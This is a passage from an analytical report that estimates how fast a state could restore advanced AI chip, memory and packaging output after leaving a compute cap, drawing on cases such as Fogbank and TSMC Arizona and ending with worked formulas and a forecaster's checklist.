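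Engineers built a new facility and worked out a process, but the material had unexpected faults. According to a later account from Los Alamos, this was because modern equipment removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes might have omitted it. Solving the production problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warheads by about a year. Regular production resumed in 2008, eight years after the decision.

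The eight years spent on Fogbank include planning and construction, and a government in a hurry could have moved faster. But Fogbank was one material, and the programme had ample funding and a specimen to compare with each new batch. A fab uses hundreds of chemicals and gases, many made by outside companies using their own unpublished methods. If several of those companies had closed, engineers would have to trace similar faults through a process with hundreds of steps.

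### TSMC's move to Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, gives an idea of how long it takes to pass on skills that are still in daily use. The company announced the project in May 2020, began construction in April 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. Local construction unions disputed that explanation.

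Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. That was about a year longer than VerWey's average for American fabs, most of which were simpler.

Early yields at TSMC's American fab were good. According to an October 2024 Bloomberg report, the head of TSMC's American business told a webinar that the share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than in comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC doesn't publish yields, so outsiders can't check the claim, and its executives had a strong incentive to report good news about a heavily subsidised project. But Apple and Nvidia have since had chips made there, which they probably wouldn't have done if yields had been very poor.

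To get this result, TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more. In mid-2024, the *New York Times* reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. TSMC had also been running the fab's process in volume elsewhere for years and had already solved its worst problems.

The Arizona results suggest that a capable company can reproduce its yields with a new workforce if it has a working fab to train recruits in and can supply about one experienced person for each recruit. A state leaving a use cap could meet those conditions, but nobody could meet them after a long shutdown.

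### Which skills survive each cap

A state leaving a use cap has kept its skills but must spread them across a larger workforce. If staffing grows in line with output at the commercial baseline of 2.2 times a year and nobody leaves, 55 per cent of employees will have less than a year's experience after the first year. That is close to the share in Arizona, but TSMC could send people there from a much larger organisation. A state that doubled its whole industry at once would have to take trainers from lines it was trying to run at full speed. The companies that expanded after 2023 faced the same problem, so the commercial baseline already reflects part of the resulting slowdown.

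A production cap preserves skill unevenly. Processor fabs that make phone chips on the same process would keep their crews in practice, while specialised packaging and memory-stacking teams could have little to do. How much skill carries over between similar products is uncertain:

- Benkard estimated that the two main versions of the L-1011 shared about 70 per cent of production tasks, even though Lockheed built them in the same plants.
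- Irwin and Klenow found only weak carry-over between generations of DRAM, with a marginally significant effect in two of seven.
- Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip.

The phone-chip case is easier than any of these because the process would not change. For HBM, ordinary DRAM production would preserve the skills needed to make memory dies but not those needed to thin, stack and join them.

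Even a small quota of AI chips can limit the loss of know-how. In Argote and colleagues' equation, a line that settles at a tenth of its former output eventually keeps a tenth of its former experience. At a 20 per cent learning rate, its unit costs would be about 2.1 times as high as before. A line that stopped completely for ten years, retaining 96 per cent of its experience each month, would restart with unit costs nearly five times as high as before. Spreading a quota across several factories would keep more teams in practice than using it at one site, though each team would have less work.

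After a one-year shutdown, a state could probably rehire most of its engineers and lose some months. After ten years, Fogbank is a better guide than the L-1011, and the forecaster should allow years for engineers to rediscover what was lost. This delay only partly overlaps with the 25 to 31 months needed to build a fab, because engineers can't tune a process until the tools are running.

Suppliers may lose their skills before the fabs do. A large chipmaker can move engineers to other work, but a small company that makes one chemical for advanced lithography may have no other customers. Phone-chip production would keep many of these companies in business under a production cap, but a shutdown of all advanced fabs would eliminate the market for EUV machines, their mirrors and the light-sensitive coatings used with them. A state that had paid its own fab crews to stay would still have to wait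 for the slowest of these suppliers to recover.

### Keeping or recovering the skill

A government that expects a cap to fail could order its chipmakers to keep complete records. Modern fabs are much better placed than Y-12 was in the 1980s, because their tools automatically log huge amounts of data on every wafer. Engineers could compare a restarted process with those logs and find many of the differences. But logs cover only what somebody chose to measure, and the Fogbank impurity would not have appeared in them unless a chemist had thought to test for it.

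Retained teams are more reliable, provided they keep making something. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* mentions the Ise shrine in Japan, which is rebuilt every 20 years partly to pass on building techniques. A state could similarly maintain its chipmaking skills by running a small pilot line of a few hundred wafers a month. That should preserve the ability to diagnose faults, but not the experience of running a large factory. Inspectors would have to permit the line, and a rival might reasonably see it as preparation for breakout.

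Retired engineers could shorten the recovery if the state finds them in time. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, joined SMIC as joint chief executive in 2017, and SMIC began volume production of 14-nanometre chips two years later. SMIC was already a working company when he joined, unlike Wuhan Hongxin, which hired a more senior TSMC veteran. A few experts seem to help most when they have an existing workforce to direct, and after 20 years of closure a state might lack both the experts and the workforce.

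AI could take over part of the work, but the published evidence from chipmaking is limited. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik and colleagues at the toolmaker Lam Research set up a contest in which engineers and algorithms tried to find the right settings for a simulated etching step at the lowest cost. Algorithms working alone rarely beat the best engineer. The cheapest method, in which an expert made the early progress and an algorithm made the final adjustments, cut the cost roughly in half.

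The AI models of 2026 are far more capable than the algorithms in that contest and might also supply some of the early judgement. Nobody appears to have published a test of this in a restarted fab. Still, the contest suggests that a state with a few remaining experts would gain more from AI than one with none, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that software will replace a lost workforce.

### Restored wafers, missing chips

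A state's fabs can process as many wafers as before the cap but produce fewer working chips, so wafer numbers alone don't show that its chip industry has recovered. Overlooking this is the easiest mistake to make, because outsiders can estimate wafer numbers from purchases of blank wafers, electricity use and building size, but usually can't see yields.

This mistake especially affects AI chips because their dies are large. The example below uses the random-defect formula from the discussion of Huawei's dies and assumes that a restarted fab has 0.3 defects per square centimetre, up from 0.1 before the cap.

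| Die | Yield before the cap | Yield after the restart | Change in good dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 square centimetre | 90% | 74% | Down 18% |
| AI processor, 8 square centimetres | 45% | 9% | Down 80% |

If the fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and each holds 60 AI dies, its output of good dies would fall from 540,000 a month before the cap to 109,000 afterwards. Its phone chip output would look almost normal. Designers can soften the loss by switching off faulty sections of a die and selling it as a slower model, so a sudden increase in these slower models is a warning sign. A move to smaller dies is another, as is a rise in blank wafers bought per AI chip that reaches a data centre.

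Yield recovery can also distort the ramp rate. If defects fall by 20 per cent each time the fab's total output since the restart doubles, bringing them from 0.3 back to 0.1 takes almost five doublings, or about 30 months of steady production. Output of good AI dies would rise fivefold over that period, an average of about 1.9 times a year, with no increase in wafer output. A forecaster who saw only finished chips might mistake this for an expansion close to the commercial baseline and project it forward, but growth would slow sharply as yields approached their old level. To avoid this error, the forecaster should estimate wafer growth and yield growth separately and extend only the first.

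## Working out an estimate for three kinds of cap

A forecaster can combine the corrections for tools, stored parts, public money, lost suppliers and lost skill in two formulas. The output formula gives the number of finished chips a month:

chips = packaging yield × the smallest of *P*, *M* and *C*

*P* is the number of chips that fabs can supply with working processor dies, *M* is the number that memory makers can supply with stacks, and *C* is the number of packages that the packaging lines can start. *P* excludes faulty dies because they never reach the packaging line. Packaging yield applies to all three quantities, since a failed package also ruins the good dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI accounts for these losses in the same way and reports that 50 to 85 per cent of dies typically work on advanced processes.

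The time formula gives the wait, in years, until a state reaches a target:

time to target = restart time + ln(target ÷ restarted capacity) ÷ ln *g*

Restarted capacity includes the lines that never stopped and those the state has reopened, and *g* is the yearly growth factor after the restart. If restarted capacity meets the target, the estimate is just the restart time.

Idle lines, stored tools and lines that a government takes from other products all raise the restarted capacity. Missing skills lengthen the restart, lower the yield or both. Losing suppliers lowers *g*. Public money can raise *g*, but only once new factories open. The time formula excludes stockpiled chips.

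### A worked example

Suppose a state wants to package 60,000 wafers a month, a little less than TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. 聯合新聞網 reports that DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end AI processors to ship in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8 per cent of them, or about 22.3 million. Dividing that by the 2.165 million wafers that TSMC's customers will need gives about ten chips per wafer, so the state's target is roughly 600,000 chips a month.

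The capacities and the nine-month restart in the table are illustrative. The growth factor of 2.2 is the commercial baseline for packaging, and the time to rebuild after a shutdown is the earlier estimate for a new processor fab in Taiwan.

| Case | Running at the start (wafers a month) | Idle | Restart or rebuilding | Growth to 60,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial path | 10,000 | None | None | 27 months | 27 months |
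| Use cap | 40,000 | None | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Production cap | 10,000 | 30,000 | 9 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Shutdown, then a first line of 10,000 | None | None | 25–31 months | 27 months | 52–58 months |

Under the production cap, the state has capacity for 40,000 wafers a month once the idle lines reopen and must expand it by a factor of 1.5. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, this takes ln(1.5)/ln(2.2) = 0.405/0.788 = 0.514 years, or 6.2 months. Restarting the idle lines takes nine months, so the total is just over 15 months.

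The six months under the use cap are probably too short for a state surprised by the collapse. Chen reported in July 2026 that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive, so a state could add capacity for 20,000 wafers a month in six months only if the tools were already on order. It would also have to expand faster than TSMC did in 2024 or 2025, when adding that much capacity would have taken between seven and ten months.

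If the use cap had left no spare wafers to divert and *g* fell to 1.5, the state would need exactly a year.

The same check supports the 27-month estimate for the commercial path. Adding capacity for 50,000 wafers a month would take 26 months at TSMC's 2024 pace and 18 months at its 2025 pace.

The rebuilding time is the least certain figure in the shutdown estimate. Epoch AI allows four to five years for a new advanced fab, partly because American permits can take so long, which would raise the total to between 75 and 87 months. Opening the first line at 20,000 wafers a month instead of 10,000 would save ten and a half months, the time the baseline takes to double. These figures exclude the effect of lost know-how, which could add years after a long shutdown.

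### Testing the production-cap result

The 15-month figure depends on inputs that outsiders would rarely know well. Each row of the table changes one input, except the last, which changes two.

| Change to the production-cap case | Months to target |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The running lines also expand at 2.2 times a year during the restart | 12 |
| Growth of 1.8 times a year after the restart | 17 |
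| Half the logarithmic growth rate, for lost suppliers | 21 |
| Half of the idle lines never reopen | 22 |
| Yield at 60 per cent of its former level | 23 |
| Restart takes 18 months | 24 |
| Lost suppliers and 60 per cent yield together | 37 |

The growth factor of 1.8 comes from TSMC, which expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Using it adds only two months here because the state needs 50 per cent more capacity, but it adds more than nine months on the commercial path, where capacity has to grow sixfold.

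Halving the logarithm of the yearly growth factor doubles the doubling time from 10.5 months to 21 and lowers the factor from 2.2 to 1.48, which is almost the same as the recent growth in the computing power of Huawei's chips. At that rate the state would still beat the commercial path, because it only needs its capacity to grow by more than about 1.3 times a year after the restart. The forecast growth in SMIC's advanced wafers is close to that threshold, so a state with China's difficulties in making processors might gain almost nothing from its idle lines.

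At 60 per cent of the former yield, 40,000 wafers produce as many working packages as 24,000 did before. The state then has to grow by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.5, which takes 14 months. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes yield never recovers. If only the reopened lines had lower yield, the total would be about 21 months, and if engineers fixed the problem within the first year or so, the total would return to about 15.

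Losing suppliers alone adds six months and low yield alone adds eight, but together they add 22. Low yield means the state has to expand further, and losing suppliers slows all of that expansion. A forecaster who simply added the two separate delays would expect the state to reach the target in 29 months, eight months too early.

### Adding a stockpile

Stored dies and memory would not help in this example, because packaging is the slowest step and they would have to wait for it along with new parts. Finished chips would help immediately. In the table, the state under the production cap is assumed to have a million finished chips and to get ten chips from each wafer.

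| Months after the decision | Chips made so far | Total with the stockpile | Gain | Output per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (idle lines reopen) | 0.9 million | 1.9 million | 111% | 400,000 |
| 12 | 2.2 million | 3.2 million | 45% | 490,000 |
| 24 | 11.1 million | 12.1 million | 9% | 1.07 million |

The last column would be the same without the stockpile. A million chips equal ten months' production at the start and less than one month's after two years.

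### When the state leads, then falls behind

A state with idle lines can overtake the commercial path and later fall behind it if the state's output grows more slowly. The table compares the commercial path with the production-cap case in which the state has lost its suppliers. Both start at 10,000 wafers a month.

| Months after the decision | Commercial path | State without foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
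| 9 | 18,000 | 40,000 |
| 12 | 22,000 | 44,000 |
| 24 | 48,000 | 65,000 |
| 36 | 106,000 | 97,000 |
| 48 | 234,000 | 144,000 |

The state is slightly behind until its idle lines reopen. It then leads until about month 33, when both paths reach 89,000 wafers a month. In general:

months of lead after the restart = 12 × ln *L* ÷ (ln *g* of the commercial path − ln *g* of the state)

*L* is the state's capacity divided by the commercial path's capacity on the day the idle lines reopen. Here it is 2.2, which gives a lead of 24 months. The lead in total wafers packaged lasts longer, until about month 46, because the state built up a surplus while it was ahead.

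A government should therefore expect state-directed expansion to outpace the commercial baseline in the two years after a collapse, but to lag behind it over a five-year contest. If yield also fell to 60 per cent, the commercial path would overtake the state-directed one at about month 18, long before either reached 60,000.

### When packaging is not the slowest step

The example uses packaging because its commercial record is the clearest, but packaging may not be the main limit on the state's expansion. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage that began in 2025 to last through 2027, and it expects advanced processor wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

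Different companies can hit different limits at the same time. On one day in March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory as the bottleneck while a Broadcom executive blamed TSMC's production capacity. CNAS, which collected both remarks, also reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a packaging shortage.

Packaging is also easier to find elsewhere than advanced memory or processors. TrendForce estimated in June that outside packaging companies would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's capacity in 2026, and expected the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027. Amazon plans to use Intel's rival method for some of its Trainium3 chips from the first half of 2027. However, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that the shortage had spread to production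 equipment, substrates and packaging materials, so a state with plenty of packaging lines might still be unable to run them at full capacity.

The safest method is to apply the time formula to each step and take the latest date. In the table, the restarted capacities are invented, but the growth factors are commercial: 1.5 for the world's advanced wafer output, 1.9 for high-bandwidth memory and 2.2 for packaging. Every step takes nine months to restart, and the target is enough capacity for 600,000 chips a month.

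| Step | Restarted capacity (chips a month) | Growth per year | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 500,000 | 1.5 times | 14 |
| Memory | 250,000 | 1.9 times | 25 |
| Packaging | 400,000 | 2.2 times | 15 |

With these numbers and a packaging yield of 95 per cent, the state would produce about 237,000 chips per month after the restart, and a shortage of memory would delay the target by ten months. A forecaster who counted only packaging lines would see capacity reach the target on time and might not notice that many of the lines were idle for lack of memory.

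### Data centres and electricity

New chips need a building, cooling and power before they can run. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips themselves account for about 40 per cent of an AI data centre's electricity at peak. If each chip draws one kilowatt, the site needs 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At 600,000 chips a month, the state would have to open a one-gigawatt site every 20 days, each using roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected only five sites of that size to come online in all of 2026.

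Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build and a very large one up to three, while a large power plant takes two to three. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing servers and connecting the network takes another 150 days after the roof is on.

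Builders can work much faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, helped by an existing factory building. Since Colossus opened, the computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is faster than packaging has grown, but the size of the largest site is weak evidence about the total supply of powered space.

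Construction can overlap with chip production, so the forecaster should compare the two dates instead of adding the delays together.

- **Use cap.** Companies have been building sites for chips that the factories were already making. Only the extra chips need extra sites, and the government can also take over sites that were doing permitted work.
- **Production cap.** The mismatch is likely to be worst here. Suppose builders have been preparing space for 100,000 chips a month, and production jumps to 400,000 when the idle lines reopen in month 9. If larger sites open in month 12, about a million chips will have piled up. If they open in month 24, the pile could reach almost nine million.
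- **Shutdown.** Data centres and power plants should be ready before the chips, provided that the state starts building them at the same time as the fabs.

According to Singh, Amazon was keeping some of its Nvidia servers in warehouses until there was enough power to run them. Singh also describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, in which the company expected about $5 billion of Nvidia servers in August 2026 and $3 billion a month afterwards. *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (卜) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that by 2028 American data centres will lack about a third of the electricity that the bank's predicted chip sales would require. Goldman Sachs thinks only half of planned data-centre capacity may materialise in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) points to shortages of equipment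 and labour and to slow permits.

This evidence seems to conflict with CNAS's judgement in May that chips had replaced power as the tightest constraint. Both could be right, since Amazon may be short of power while a competitor is short of chips. The tightest constraint could also have changed over the summer. CNAS adds that a company expecting a power shortage orders fewer chips, which discourages chipmakers from expanding. The commercial baseline may therefore already include some of the delay caused by power shortages.

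A state could shorten the wait by replacing old chips in existing data centres with new ones that do more work for the same electricity, which the research firm BloombergNEF has suggested as a remedy for the current shortage. It could also take power from other users or exempt sites from permits. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Part of the resulting slowdown comes from investors who want to see returns before they fund the next stage. A government could instead commit the money for several stages at once. Epoch AI accepts that political will might shorten lead times but doubts that anyone could shorten them enough to avoid a slowdown.

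### A checklist for the forecaster

1. Name the state, its allies, the target and the day from which to count. Start again if a supplier country changes sides. Count from an earlier day if the state turns out to have ordered tools or hired engineers before it announced its departure.
2. List running, idle and stored capacity for processors, memory and packaging separately. Inspectors' tool counts should change these figures, as should evidence that the state is stripping some machines to repair others.
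3. Estimate the restart time. Shorten it if the state has kept a pilot line running or test wafers are already passing, and lengthen it if retired engineers have not returned or a chemical supplier has closed.
4. Choose a growth factor: 2.2 for packaging if the state has spare wafers and willing suppliers, about 1.5 if it has lost many of its suppliers, and less under a complete embargo. Raise it when new cleanrooms open and tools arrive on time. A government's announcement of more money is not enough.
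5. Correct for yield. Lower it if the state sells more cut-down chips, switches to smaller dies or buys more blank wafers for each chip that reaches a data centre.
6. Apply the time formula to each step and take the latest date. If dies are piling up in warehouses, memory or packaging is the limit. If memory is piling up too, look at packaging.
7. Add stockpiled chips to the totals but leave them out of the growth rate. Revise the amount if customs records or distributors' accounts show unexplained purchases.
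8. Compare the chip date with the date when sites and power will be ready. Satellite images of construction and orders for turbines and transformers should move the second date, and racks sitting in storage are a sign that it is already the later one.
9. Repeat the calculation with several bad inputs at once, then with several good ones. Changing one input at a time makes the range look too narrow.
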